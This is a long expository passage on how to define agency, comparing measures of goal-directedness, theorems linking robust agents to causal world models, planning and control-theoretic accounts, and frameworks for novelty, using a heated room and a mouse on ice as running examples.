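MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), two of whom had also worked on *Discovering Agents*, object that it requires someone to label mechanisms by hand and gives only a yes or a no. Their alternative, in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measures how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. A mouse that sees where the cheese is scores 0.19 if it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, and 0.69 if it always does. The second score is the natural logarithm of two, the maximum for one choice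 between two options.

This score does not require a changed world. A frozen policy can earn the maximum if it receives the cheese's position as an input. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its choices are equally predictable from the goal. So if someone reversed the frozen mouse's movements, it would miss the cheese every time and keep its full score. MacDermott and colleagues note that making the score negative for results worse than chance would fix this. The reversed mouse would then score below zero, but a mouse that could never adapt would still earn the maximum as long as nobody reversed its movements.

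### Whether the changes have to be new

Kenton and colleagues define an agent without reference to a system's history. The experimenter decides which mechanisms to change, and the mouse may have encountered all of those changes before. A mouse that grew up on both kinds of ice and memorized a policy for each would switch from right to left as readily as one that had to work out what to do, so both would meet the definition.

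The paper's theorem that the method recovers the correct diagram assumes that the experimenter can impose every deterministic relation between a variable and its causes, and that the system responds optimally each time. *Robust agents learn causal world models* gives a 2024 theorem that links this kind of optimal adaptation to knowledge of causal structure. For the mouse's choice and position there are only four deterministic relations: the position can follow the choice, reverse it, be always left, or be always right. A mouse with a short list of memorized policies would probably fail if the list didn't cover all four. But the experiments cover only the variables in the diagram. A trapdoor in the middle square is not a value of p or q, so no experiment on this diagram includes it.

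The procedure also gives the mouse time to get used to each change. The experimenter measures the policy over a large number of runs, and only after learning has settled, when the ice is no longer new to the mouse. Kenton and colleagues note that complete precision would take infinitely many runs. A mouse that needs ten thousand runs to change direction therefore passes as fully as one that needs two. Speed matters in the heated room, where crossed wires make the room cold within hours. A controller that took a week to discover the fault would eventually adapt its policy, but too late to keep the room from freezing.

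An experimenter could make the procedure a test of novelty by choosing mechanism changes that are absent from a stated history and counting the results of the early runs. The original thermostat would fail both versions. The patched one would cope with crossed wires but might fail with a working pump that takes several hours to warm up, because the room would cool while the pump was running and the installer's instruction would then reverse a correct output. The definition alone explains why a change in how actions work is a better test of agency than a cold night, but not why it should matter that nobody foresaw the change.

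### Agency without learning

*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues, 2026) defines agency as the capacity to act on predictions, without requiring learning. Intelligence also requires a system to learn from its interactions, monitor how well that learning works, and change what it observes and does when the learning stops working. On these definitions, coping with a changed world would be a sign of intelligence, and a system that can't do it may still be an agent.

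They tested frozen policies that control a simulated running animal, and classed them as agents without intelligence. They introduced eight kinds of change during the runs, including altered forces or gravity and noise in the sensors. A separate monitoring program detected 89 per cent of the changes, compared with 44 per cent for a monitor that used only the reward. Because the policies stayed frozen, they would generally not count as agents under Kenton and colleagues' definition.

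The disagreement is partly about words, since Yudkowsky also made breadth a part of intelligence. But Hafez and colleagues give three mathematical conditions for agency, and these lead to strange verdicts. Let S be the state that a system acts on, A its action and S' the state that follows, and let H stand for uncertainty. The first condition is that the state does not fully determine the action, or H(A | S) > 0. The second is that the action affects what happens next beyond what the state already predicts. The third is that predicting forwards, from state and action to outcome, leaves a different amount of uncertainty from inferring backwards. The difference is

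H(S' | S, A) − H(S, A | S') = H(S') − H(S) − H(A | S)

If a system's statistics are steady, H(S') equals H(S), so the difference is −H(A | S). The third condition then follows from the first.

The ordinary thermostat fails the first condition because the temperature completely determines its output. A planner that always calculates the same best action from the same information fails it too. With a little random noise added to its output, the thermostat meets all three conditions in a steady room, though it makes no predictions and regulates the temperature slightly worse. If someone then crosses the wires, the output still varies and affects the temperature, so the thermostat continues to meet the first two conditions while it chills the room, at least until the pump reaches its maximum output.

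## The view that planning with a model is what matters

Under Hafez and colleagues' conditions for agency, a noisy thermostat that predicts nothing counts as an agent. One remedy is to require that an agent be a planner, a system that searches its possible actions for one that its world model predicts will reach the target. Surviving a novel perturbation is then only evidence of planning, much as a right answer to an unfamiliar exam question is evidence that a student understands the subject.

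This view explains why it should matter that nobody foresaw a change. A heating system can cope with crossed wires by reversing its output. If an installer foresaw the fault, the installer may have worked out that solution and stored it in the system. If nobody foresaw it, the system is more likely to have worked out the solution itself. Other explanations remain, however, because a controller that simply tries both directions also recovers.

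On this view, a machine's history matters only as evidence of whether it plans, so identical machines are always classified the same way. The patched thermostat and its accidental twin are not agents, because neither searches for a plan. A planner is still an agent even if its designer turns out to have foreseen the fault it repairs.

Surviving a novel perturbation does not by itself show that a system plans with a model, because flexible behaviour might not require one. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) trace this possibility to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can emerge from loops of perception and action without internal representations. Three theorems, from 1970, 2024 and 2025, bear on whether he was right.

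### A search loop inside a control loop

In *Feedback is central to agency*, Alex Flint calls a planning machine of this sort a two-level adaptive system. His example is a self-driving car that observes the vehicles around it and looks for a plan for the next few seconds or minutes. The car simulates many plans to see whether each would cause a collision or get it to its destination. This search is a feedback loop, because an optimization algorithm keeps adjusting the plan until it works. Driving adds a second loop around the first, in which the car moves, the traffic reacts, and new observations start a new search. Model-predictive control, a standard engineering method, has this structure.

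Suppose a model-predictive controller runs the heated room. It is 10 degrees outside and 16 inside, and the heat pump works normally, with a maximum output of 2 units. The controller plans five hours ahead, with one output for each hour. Its search might start with zero output throughout, which lets the simulated room cool, and then raise the outputs until the simulated room reaches 20 degrees as fast as the pump allows. The plan is then 2 units for three hours, 1.35 for the fourth and 1 for the fifth. The controller carries out only the first hour of this plan, and its model predicts that the room will reach 17.3 degrees by the end of that hour. If someone has opened a window and the thermometer reads 15 instead, the controller drops the rest of the plan and searches again from 15.

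The open window perturbs the outer loop, and overwriting a half-finished plan perturbs the inner one. A well-designed search recovers from the overwriting, much as Flint's square-root program recovers when someone changes its estimate.

But neither loop repairs the model. If someone crosses the wires, this controller keeps simulating a pump that heats. Every hour it finds the room colder than predicted, computes a new plan and orders more output, which cools the room further. The planner that recovered from crossed wires in the heated room had a third process, which used the failed predictions to correct g. Re-planning is therefore enough to recover from a displaced state, but recovering from a changed mechanism may also require a new model.

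Flint does not treat planning as the mark of agency. He counts trees as sophisticated adaptive systems too, though they run no known search. If planning is the mark of agency, then a tree can survive more perturbations than a planner and still not be an agent.

### What a good regulator has to contain

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, tried to prove that successful control requires a model. In their setting, a regulator's action R and the state S of the rest of the system jointly determine an outcome Z. Regulation succeeds when the outcomes vary as little as possible, as measured by the entropy H(Z), which is zero if the outcome is always the same. Their theorem is that the simplest of the best regulators always takes the same action in the same state. Its actions therefore follow from a mapping

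h: S → R

and this mapping is what they call a model.

The proof relies on the fact that entropy falls when probability shifts from a less likely outcome to a more likely one. Suppose half of all nights are cold and half are mild, and a heater has a high and a low setting. The room is comfortable with high heat on a cold night or low heat on a mild one, and chilly with low heat on a cold night. A regulator that uses low heat on mild nights but tosses a coin on cold ones leaves the room comfortable on three nights in four and chilly on the fourth, which gives an entropy of 0.81 bits. Using high heat more often on cold nights would make comfort more likely and lower the entropy, so the coin-tossing regulator isn't the best. If both settings produced the same outcome on cold nights, the coin toss wouldn't raise the entropy, but the simplest regulator would still use only one setting on those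 nights.

The standard criticism is that such a mapping can be trivial. In a cellar where low heat gives the right temperature every night, the simplest optimal regulator is a heater stuck on low, and by the theorem it counts as a model of the weather. Richens and colleagues, who credit John Wentworth with further discussion of the point, do not accept a fixed rule from states to actions as meaningful evidence of a model. Conant and Ashby were aware of the danger, and after surveying many kinds of similarity between systems, they remarked that adjusting the definitions could seemingly make almost any claim true. Their measure of success also depends only on constancy, so a pump that kept the room permanently frozen would score perfectly.

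A less trivial case comes from their distinction between error-controlled and cause-controlled regulators. An ordinary thermostat is error-controlled. It responds only after the temperature has changed, so some variation always remains. A cause-controlled regulator senses the disturbance directly. For example, when ice-cold air blows past a cow, nerves in its skin detect the cold and its blood temperature rises without falling first.

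The heated room could have a cause-controlled heater with an outdoor thermometer and the rule

u = 0.1(20 − T_out)

This holds the room at exactly 20 degrees in any weather, if the pump is powerful enough. The 0.1 in the rule is the rate at which the walls lose heat, so the rule plausibly contains some knowledge of the room. But it doesn't predict anything or compare alternatives. If someone crosses the wires when it is 10 degrees outside, the room settles at 0. The theorem doesn't cover this failure, because it assumes that each action always has the same effect in a given state.

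### What adaptation to a known change requires

In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent with low regret across a sufficiently large set of changes to its environment must have an approximate causal model of that environment. Regret is how far the agent's performance falls short of the best it could have achieved.

The idea behind the proof is to find the point at which an agent changes its mind. Suppose a technician decides each morning whether to pack a spare valve for the next heat pump. She scores a point if she packs it and the pump's valve is broken, or leaves it behind and the valve works. An experimenter wants to know r, the chance that a valve is broken in a pump with a new filter. He tells her that the next pump has a new filter with probability q, and that otherwise someone has deliberately broken its valve. She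 packs the spare when q is near zero and leaves it behind when q is near one. If she switches at q = 0.625, the valve must be equally likely to be broken or working at that point:

0.625r + 0.375 = 0.5

So r = 0.2. The experimenter can find out whether the filter affects the valve by repeating the procedure with old filters. She learns this from her packing, without opening a pump.

Richens and Everitt repeat this step for every variable that affects success, setting the others by intervention, until they have recovered the causal diagram and its probabilities. When regret is small but not zero, the errors in those probabilities grow roughly in proportion to it, and weak causal links may go undetected. Conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions.

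The theorem requires the agent to do well under every change of a certain type to every relevant variable. The changes can fix a variable's value, shift it or swap its values, and the experimenter can mix them at random. Surviving a single change is much weaker evidence. A controller that recovers from crossed wires has shown only that it can tell heating from cooling, which is knowledge of the sign of g.

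The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which change has occurred, as the technician does when she hears about the filters before she packs. Richens and Everitt argue that this makes the task easier, so any knowledge the easier task requires is also necessary for coping with unknown changes. An agent that did well without being told could do equally well when told, by ignoring the information.

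That argument is valid, but its premise is hard to satisfy. The theorem also assumes that no single policy is best in every version of the environment. If someone secretly changes the filters and the technician can observe nothing relevant, she packs as she did before, which cannot be right for both kinds of pump. An agent can have low regret after an unannounced change only if its observations reveal the change, and gathering them may take time.

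To survive a perturbation it isn't told about, an agent must therefore diagnose the change as well as respond to it. The theorem concerns the knowledge behind the response, not how the agent finds out what has changed or how much damage occurs in the meantime. In the heated room, the planner had to double the heater's output for a while to distinguish a weak heater from a cold day. An agent with a perfect causal model could still let the room get too cold if the diagnosis took too long.

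The theorem does not cover the heated room, because Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its success. Running a heater violates this assumption by changing the temperature, whereas packing a valve does not break or repair the one in the pump. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to cases like the heater but have not proved it.

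### Reading the ice off a mouse's choices

In the 2025 theorem, actions do change the environment, and the experimenter varies the agent's goals. Richens and colleagues conclude that if an agent can pursue many goals with several steps each, its policy contains the transition probabilities, meaning the chance that each action in each state leads to each possible next state.

Kenton and colleagues' mouse can illustrate the method. When it chooses right in the middle square, it lands on the right with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips left. An observer who does not know this number can give the mouse a goal with two alternatives:

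- step right first, then choose right from the middle square ten times and land on the right at most k times;
- step left first, then do the same and land on the right more than k times.

Between attempts the mouse walks back to the middle. Its first step doesn't affect the ten attempts, but it commits the mouse to one alternative. A mouse that is good at reaching goals picks the more likely one.

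| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.22 | 0.78 | Left |
| 7 | 0.47 | 0.53 | Left |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.24 | Right |

The mouse switches at k = 8. The algorithm subtracts a half and divides by the ten attempts, giving 7.5/10 = 0.75, which happens to be exactly right. On ice where the true probability is 0.60, the mouse switches at k = 6, so the estimate is 0.55. A hundred attempts would improve the estimate to 0.595. The observer needs to see only the mouse's first steps, not any slips.

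For the general theorem, let n be the greatest number of successive sub-goals in a goal. Let δ be the agent's failure rate, defined so that it reaches every such goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. The agent's policy then determines each transition probability p with an error of at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Ten attempts amount to 21 sub-goals, so a perfect mouse must encode p to within 0.14. For goals with a thousand attempts, even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one must encode p to within about 0.04.

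The proof assumes a finite environment that the agent observes completely, in which it can eventually get from any state to any other. Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method in random environments with 20 states and five actions. As the agents' training increased from 500 to 10,000 random steps, the average error in the recovered probabilities for goals of depth 50 fell from 0.157 to 0.034, even though every agent failed completely at some goals and so broke the theorem's assumption. But all the agents already planned with a learned model, so the experiment shows that the method can recover an existing model and doesn't independently test whether agents trained without one acquire it anyway.

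However, Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can infer any limit on a transition probability from the policy of an optimal myopic agent, which cares only about the next step. They consider an environment in which every action has the same effect. Any choice there is optimal, so the agent's choices give no information about the probabilities. In less extreme environments, an optimal myopic agent's policy does reveal which action is more likely to bring about an outcome, but not how likely the outcome is under either action. Knowing which action is more likely to work can be enough to survive a mechanism change. A controller in the heated room that knows which direction warms the room can recover from crossed wires without knowing the size of g.

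The 2025 theorem also assumes that the way the environment works never changes. If someone reverses the ice overnight and the mouse's policy stays the same, the mouse takes the same first steps and the observer still reads off 0.75, although the true figure is now 0.25. Reaching new goals and coping with changed mechanisms are separate abilities, and Richens and colleagues conclude that the second requires strictly more knowledge. An agent can plan well without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, but may need to know once someone intervenes on one of them.

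So neither modern theorem covers a machine that survives an unannounced change in the effects of its own actions. The 2024 theorem covers changes only when the agent knows about them and its decisions do not affect the relevant variables. In the 2025 theorem, actions can have consequences, but those consequences stay fixed. Together, the theorems make Brooks's position harder to hold for very versatile agents, but they do not establish that a system needs a model to survive any particular novel perturbation.

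### From a model to a plan, and from a plan to an agent

An agent can contain a model without planning with it. A mouse could pass the observer's test with eleven memorized first steps, one for each k from 0 to 10, and the observer would still read off 0.75. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that a model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. They write that the agent must have learned the model, but a builder who knew the ice could have installed the same eleven answers. A large enough lookup table could imitate a planner in the same way, so the theorems can't distinguish a planner from a machine whose builder did the planning in advance.

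To find out whether a system uses its model, researchers have to look inside the system. Richens and Everitt discuss an experiment by Li and colleagues on a neural network that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network had formed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered it, the predicted moves changed to match the altered board, even for boards outside the range of its training. A list of memorized games would not respond this way, so the result is good evidence that the network uses a representation of the board. However, predicting which moves are legal does not require comparing where they lead.

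We also can't infer from a system's failure under a novel perturbation that it doesn't plan with a model. A system can have a good model and still do badly because it searches badly, and Richens and colleagues note that their method may then miss what the model contains. Planning also fails when the model cannot represent the change, as with the planner whose designer allowed only positive values of g. If planning is what matters, that planner is still an agent even though it fails to stop the room from freezing.

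Planning alone also doesn't seem to be enough for agency. A navigation program can search a map for the shortest route and print it, but the printed route won't change when the driver misses a turn. This program has Flint's inner loop without the outer one. Requiring both loops excludes it and still includes the self-driving car, but makes feedback part of the definition again.

People pose a different problem for this view because they act from habit much of the time. A driver who takes her usual road home without thinking isn't planning, but she is still an agent. A defender can reply that the ability to plan is enough, even when unused. But the evidence for that ability is what she would do if the road were closed. This is close to Kenton and colleagues' test of whether a system would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

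### Authority over one's own design

Two accounts from 2026 agree that ordinary feedback falls short of agency, but they draw the line in different places. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, define agency as a controller's authority to change its own design while it is running. They distinguish this from autonomy, which is the ability to act without outside intervention under a fixed design. A machine can be fully autonomous and have no agency. Their five levels are cumulative:

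| Level | What the controller can change while running | Example in the heated room |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | An ordinary thermostat |
| 2 | Its parameters and memory | A thermostat that raises its own gain |
| 3 | Which ready-made controller or tool it uses | A thermostat that calls a planner when the error is large |
| 4 | How its components are connected | A controller that adds a temperature estimator before its planner |
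| 5 | Its goals and overall design | A controller that chooses a new set-point |

This ordering ranks systems differently from one based on planning. A model-predictive controller with a fixed model and goal belongs at level 1, because it follows a fixed rule from information to action, however much searching the rule involves. If it also corrects g, it belongs at level 2, with a thermostat that raises its gain and drives a reversed pump harder. In Eslami and Yu's simulations, switching between two controllers when one measured quantity crosses a threshold counts as level 3. The patched thermostat, which reverses its output when the room cools, would then rank above the planner that identifies the fault itself.

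More authority can also make a system less robust. Eslami and Yu give a condition under which a controller that both adapts and switches will remain stable:

τ > ln ν / (γ − a)

Here τ is the average time between switches, and ν limits how much a switch can magnify a standard measure of the system's distance from its target. Between switches, that measure shrinks at rate γ, and adaptation reduces this rate by a. If adaptation halves the rate, the average time between switches must double to keep the same guarantee. Delays from reasoning or calling outside tools reduce the same margin. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a system that violates it may still be stable. But it shows why a level 5 controller could fail after a disturbance that a level 1 thermostat would withstand.

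### Anticipation

*A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) starts from living things. It rejects the return to a stable state as a sufficient test, because flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells can all pass it. A user sets the temperature a thermostat maintains, whereas a cell's activity helps to maintain the cell itself. The paper separates four conditions that are often conflated. Autonomy is the continual rebuilding of the structures that sustain a system, and goal-directedness is activity biased towards the system's continued viability. Agency begins when such a system anticipates possible futures and selectively adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings accordingly. An open-ended system can also remake what it measures, its means of acting and the norms it acts on.

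The four conditions are only partly ordered. López-Díaz and Gershenson trace anticipation to the way an organism's parts produce one another, not to a separate planning module. They argue that a primitive form of anticipation follows once a theory includes the different speeds at which these parts act, decay and get rebuilt. An organism could therefore be an agent without comparing simulated plans, so trees have a better chance of counting as agents than they do on the planning view.

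Acting early is also not enough for agency on this account, because the anticipation has to arise within the system and guide how it deals with its surroundings. The heater with the outdoor thermometer responds to a cold night before the room cools, but an engineer put the forecast into its rule. The planner in the heated room compares possible futures, but it does not rebuild its own parts, and someone else chose the target temperature. López-Díaz and Gershenson intend their framework to cover artificial systems, and they do not treat the source of a system's purposes as a sufficient test of agency. But a planner that recovers from every fault in the pump would still lack much of what they look for in an agent, because none of those recoveries helps keep the planner in existence.

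## The view that novelty depends on who is asking

An electrician who sees crossed wires every month might not count a planner's recovery from them as surviving something new. The same change can be absent from one record of the past and common in another, which suggests that no perturbation is novel in itself. If nothing about the machine or the fault determines which record counts, novelty cannot objectively distinguish agents from other systems.

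### One fault and four histories

Suppose a company sells a learned controller for the heated room, and its specification covers only pumps that add heat. The engineers trained it in a simulator that drew the pump's strength g at random between −1 and 1, including negative values by mistake. The controller also keeps a running estimate of g, which has narrowed to values near 1 after a winter with a working pump. An installer then crosses the wires, so the pump removes heat instead of adding it.

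| History | What it contains | Is the reversed pump novel? |
|---|---|---|
| The designer's specification | Pumps that add heat | Yes |
| The training history | Simulated pumps with g between −1 and 1 | No |
| The controller's current model | Values of g near 1 | Yes |
| The observer's knowledge | For the tenant, nothing about wiring; for the electrician, a case every month | Yes for the tenant, no for the electrician |

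These answers are all correct, but they address different questions. The specification leaves out reversed pumps, so the designers did not deliberately provide for the fault. The controller may still have learned the right response from simulated examples, in which case Kenton and colleagues would say that any agency it shows comes from the training process. The current model determines whether the controller has anything to learn when the fault occurs. The tenant's surprise shows only what the tenant expected.

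Some systems lack some of these histories. An oak has no specification, and an ordinary thermostat has no training history or model. For an animal, evolution takes the place of training, but nobody has a complete record of what its ancestors survived. Even with a complete record, someone has to judge whether a g of −0.97 was close enough to −1, which the simulator probably never produced exactly.

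### Distance from past experience

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, replace that judgement with a distance and a threshold. They separate three spaces. The world space holds the numbers that describe the task's surroundings, such as the room's temperature, the outside temperature and g. The observation space holds what reaches the system through its sensors, and the agent space holds its internal states. An observer outside the system keeps a list E of every world state the system has been through, whether or not the system remembers them. A state w is a world novelty if

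D(e, w) > δ for every e in E

where D measures how dissimilar two states are for the purposes of the task, and δ is the largest difference that still counts as the same. An observation novelty passes a similar test using only what the sensors can register. An agent novelty is an input that the system cannot match to any of its internal states, or that it flags as new.

Their worked example is CartPole, a simulation in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They compare an old world with a new one by taking the action that would be best in the old world, working out the next observation in both worlds, and squaring the difference. They then average the result over a run in the new world.

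In the heated room, if the temperature starts at 20 degrees, with 10 degrees outside and an output of 1, a working pump keeps the room at 20 for the first hour. A reversed pump would leave it at 18.1 after that hour, a weak one (g = 0.5) at 19.5, and a cold night of zero degrees outside at 19.0. The squared differences from 20 are about 3.6 for the reversed pump, 0.2 for the weak one and 0.9 for the cold night. With a threshold of 1, only the reversed pump is an observation novelty, but with a threshold of 0.5 the cold night is one too. If the controller gets an outdoor thermometer, the outside temperature becomes part of the observation that both worlds must share, and the cold night's score falls to zero even though the weather is the same.

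Boult and colleagues distinguish novelty from regret. In CartPole, controllers that could not adapt performed just as well after reasonable changes to gravity, pole length or the strength of the push, even though their predictions were now wrong. A steady sideways force did lower their performance. The tests varied the strength of the push but not its direction. Reversing the direction would swap the effects of the two actions, so a controller that could not adapt would choose the wrong one whenever the choice mattered.

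The list E contains what the system has been through, not what its designer foresaw. Crossed wires are therefore novel the first time they occur, but not the second, for both the thermostat that its installer patched against them and its accidental twin. This removes the unequal treatment of identical machines. But the patched thermostat now gets credit for surviving a novelty that its installer had planned for, and it loses that credit a month later without having changed.

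Boult and colleagues also argue that nobody can define novelty by listing ways to change the world. Any set of transformations that can be listed is by definition a closed world, so a theory that generates novelties from such a set must be incomplete. They prefer a test that anyone can apply to a change after it occurs. Their argument shows that no list contains every possible novelty, but the items on a list may still be new to a machine whose builders never saw the list. Their own test also needs a world space with chosen dimensions, and if those are two temperatures and g, the space cannot represent a door to a warmer room. They accept that each task has infinitely many theories of novelty, one for each choice of spaces, distances and thresholds.

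### The same change for every machine

Under this framework, two controllers can face the same crossed wires in the same room, but the wires are novel to only one of them because the other came from a house with bad wiring. Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023), in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, object that this rules out fair comparison, because two systems meet the same novelty only if their past experiences are identical, which is rarely true of machines built in different ways. They therefore define novelty as the difference between two environments, regardless of what any system has experienced or when the change occurs.

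They divide an environment into a domain, which contains the rules by which things change, and a scenario generator, which sets the starting conditions and how performance is scored. They define thirty R-transformations, which alter the domain, as well as T-transformations, which alter the scenario generator. In their version of CartPole, a push increases the cart's velocity by the amount of the agent's force. An experimenter can reverse the controls with two R-transformations, one that deletes this effect and another that adds a decrease of the same size. The experimenter then gives every system the same test, which other researchers can repeat.

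But the experimenter could also leave the rules alone and change the default value of the agent's force from 1 to −1, which is a T-transformation. The cart would move in exactly the same way, but the change would be described as one in starting conditions rather than in how actions work. Molineaux and colleagues acknowledge that their language allows more alternative descriptions than an earlier scheme of theirs. The reversed pump in the heated room has the same ambiguity.

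The choice of the original environment matters too. If a technician starts from the reversed room, the working pump counts as the transformation. The experimenter's starting environment is at least visible to everyone, unlike most machines' past experience. But the definition doesn't show whether a system was prepared. A controller trained on reversed pumps and one that never encountered them take the same test, and a pass means something different for each. Molineaux and colleagues agree that definitions based on a system's experience are useful for judging preparedness. They also say that their framework can supply infinitely many novelties, although these still form a closed world by Boult and colleagues' definition.

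The categories they formalize come from SAIL-ON, a research programme of the American defence agency DARPA. One covers new objects and another covers new agents, which differ from objects in having goal-oriented behaviour. According to a note in the programme's definitions, people will disagree about what "goal-oriented" means, and "that is fine". If they do, the observer's point of view affects which things are agents as well as which changes are new.

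### Agency as a way of predicting

The best-known account of agency along these lines comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *True Believers* (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. In the physical stance, an observer uses its physical make-up and the laws of physics. In the design stance, the observer assumes that it will work as designed, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. In the intentional stance, the observer treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour.

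Dennett excludes a lectern because an observer already knows that it will not move, so crediting it with a wish to stay where it is adds no predictive power. A thermostat qualifies in a minimal way. Dennett imagines giving one a way to see when occupants are shivering, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy its own fuel. The original control mechanism would work just as well attached to a water tank or a train. The enriched machine fits only a narrow range of surroundings, and if these change, it detects the difference and adjusts. He finds no "magic moment" in the progression from the simple device to a person.

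Dennett points out that the design stance covers only designed behaviour. To predict what an alarm clock will do when someone fills it with liquid helium, an observer has to go back to physics. Crossed wires cause a similar problem with the thermostat, because a tenant who relies on its design will wrongly expect a warm room. With the planner that can correct g, a tenant can still predict the outcome correctly by assuming that it wants the room at 20 degrees and will learn about the pump. On Dennett's account, novel perturbations are therefore useful for separating predictions based on design from predictions based on goals, though he does not use them this way. Whether a perturbation separates them depends on the design that the observer has in mind.

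Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice of stance into a calculation. A device description is a rule from inputs to outputs, while an agent description names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action towards it. Let M_d be the average probability that the device descriptions give to the observed behaviour, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand, and let M_g be the same for the agent descriptions. If the two classes start out equally likely, then

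P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

They tested this on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device rules used only the triangle's last move and the square in front of it, and the only possible goals were the balloons. The device class was hundreds of millions of times more likely when the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, while the agent class was about 940 times more likely when it went straight to a balloon. They consider the thermostat a borderline case because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple.

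In another run, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon but turned towards the green one before getting there. An observer who allowed for changes of goal would favour the agent description by hundreds of trillions to one, while one who assumed a single fixed goal would favour the device description by about a trillion to one. Both would be judging the same path, so the reversal comes entirely from their assumptions about whether the goal can change.

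An observer's ignorance of a fault could have the same effect. A planner that has discovered the crossed wires calls for cooling in a cold room. An observer who knows about the wires would see this as an attempt to warm the room, but one who assumes the pump is working properly would see it as a mistake. As Orseau and colleagues acknowledge, the result depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases.

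### A frame for each condition

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make a more general argument in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They start from four conditions for agency: a system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that checking any of these conditions requires a prior commitment, and they call the four commitments together a reference frame.

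Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick shows the problem with boundaries, since the stick can count as part of the person or of the surroundings. On the source of action, Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues' admission that the answer depends on the choice of variables. Goals are too easy to find, because a broken thermostat that always gives the setting "20 degrees" fits the goal of giving that setting, and any behaviour is consistent with a goal that values every outcome equally.

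Their argument about adaptation is the most relevant to novelty. Whether a thermostat's fixed rule is adaptive depends on which changes in behaviour count. They cite the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. By that standard, the useful question is which changes a system adapts to.

Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but their examples don't establish that. A boundary that includes the stick may predict a person's movements better than one that leaves it out, and they mention predictive power as a possible way to choose between frames. They offer no formal definition of a frame or settled principle for selecting one, and they describe their case as purely philosophical.

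*Agency in Physics* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion from the way physicists write. When physicists write "if we compress the gas, its temperature rises", they treat the compression as a free choice and leave out its physical causes. On this account, agency belongs to descriptions that disregard some physical links. The same is true of perturbations. A full description of the room, the pump and the installer includes the installer crossing two wires, so it contains no outside interference.

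López-Díaz and Gershenson resist this view by grounding agency in a system's own organization. Whether a cell replaces its membrane does not depend on who is watching. They require researchers to state the scale at which they look, but they think evidence could refute the resulting claims.

### The comparison with velocity

A quantity can depend on a reference and still be objective. A passenger walking forward in a train travelling at 100 kilometres per hour is moving at 5 kilometres per hour relative to the carriage and 105 relative to the ground, and anyone can check either figure. Likewise, anyone with the specification can check whether it covers reversed pumps. Dennett similarly holds that the decision to adopt the intentional stance is free, but that whether it succeeds is "perfectly objective". Orseau and colleagues' probabilities also follow by arithmetic once an observer has stated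 the possible goals, the possible rules and their weights.

But novelty has no conversion rule like the one for velocity. Someone who knows the train's speed can convert a passenger's velocity relative to the train into velocity relative to the ground, but someone who knows that the specification omits reversed pumps can't infer anything about the training history from that. At everyday speeds, observers on the train and on the ground also agree on how fast two passengers are moving relative to each other, whereas the ranking of two perturbations by novelty can reverse. In the heated room, the cold night is more novel than the weak heater when there is no outdoor thermometer, and less novel when there is one.

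Stating a reference also does not show that it is the right one. Speed limits are relative to the road because that is where the pedestrians are. If the question is whether a machine worked out a repair for itself, the specification and the training history are relevant, since either could have supplied a ready-made answer. The tenant's knowledge is irrelevant to that question, though it matters to a tenant deciding whether to trust the heating. If the question is what the machine can do now, both records may be irrelevant, because two identical machines can have different pasts. A line based on novelty can therefore be objective once someone has specified the history, but it classifies each machine together with its history, so identical machines with different histories can fall on opposite sides.

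## How far responses fixed in advance can reach

The case for treating survival of novel perturbations as a mark of agency depends on the claim that a rule fixed in advance handles only the disturbances its designer anticipated. If that is true, a machine that survives a change missing from both its specification and its training must be doing more than following such a rule. The claim holds for an ordinary thermostat with crossed wires. It is less certain for better control laws, long lists of prepared responses, and policies trained on many simulated worlds.

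### Cancelling a disturbance exactly

With 10 degrees outside, the proportional thermostat leaves the heated room at 19 degrees. Integral action removes the last degree by adding a stored value I to the output and changing it for as long as an error remains:

u = 0.9(20 − T) + I

I' = 0.25(20 − T)

The stored value stops changing only when the room is at 20. It then equals 1, the output that replaces the heat lost through the walls. If the outside temperature falls to 0, or the heater weakens to g = 0.5, the stored value climbs to 2 and the room returns to 20. The same happens if builders remove insulation and the walls lose heat twice as fast. The designer didn't have to anticipate the loss of insulation, because all three changes require the same constant increase in output.

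A disturbance that keeps changing is harder to cancel. If the outside temperature drops by one degree every hour, the output has to rise by 0.1 every hour. The stored value rises only while the room is too cold, so the room stays 0.4 degrees below its set-point. A second integrator fed by the first would remove this error. If the outside temperature instead swings five degrees either way over a day, the room swings by 0.4 degrees either way, and adding integrators never removes this swing completely. To remove it, the controller needs an oscillator with a 24-hour period, which keeps swinging even when the error is zero.

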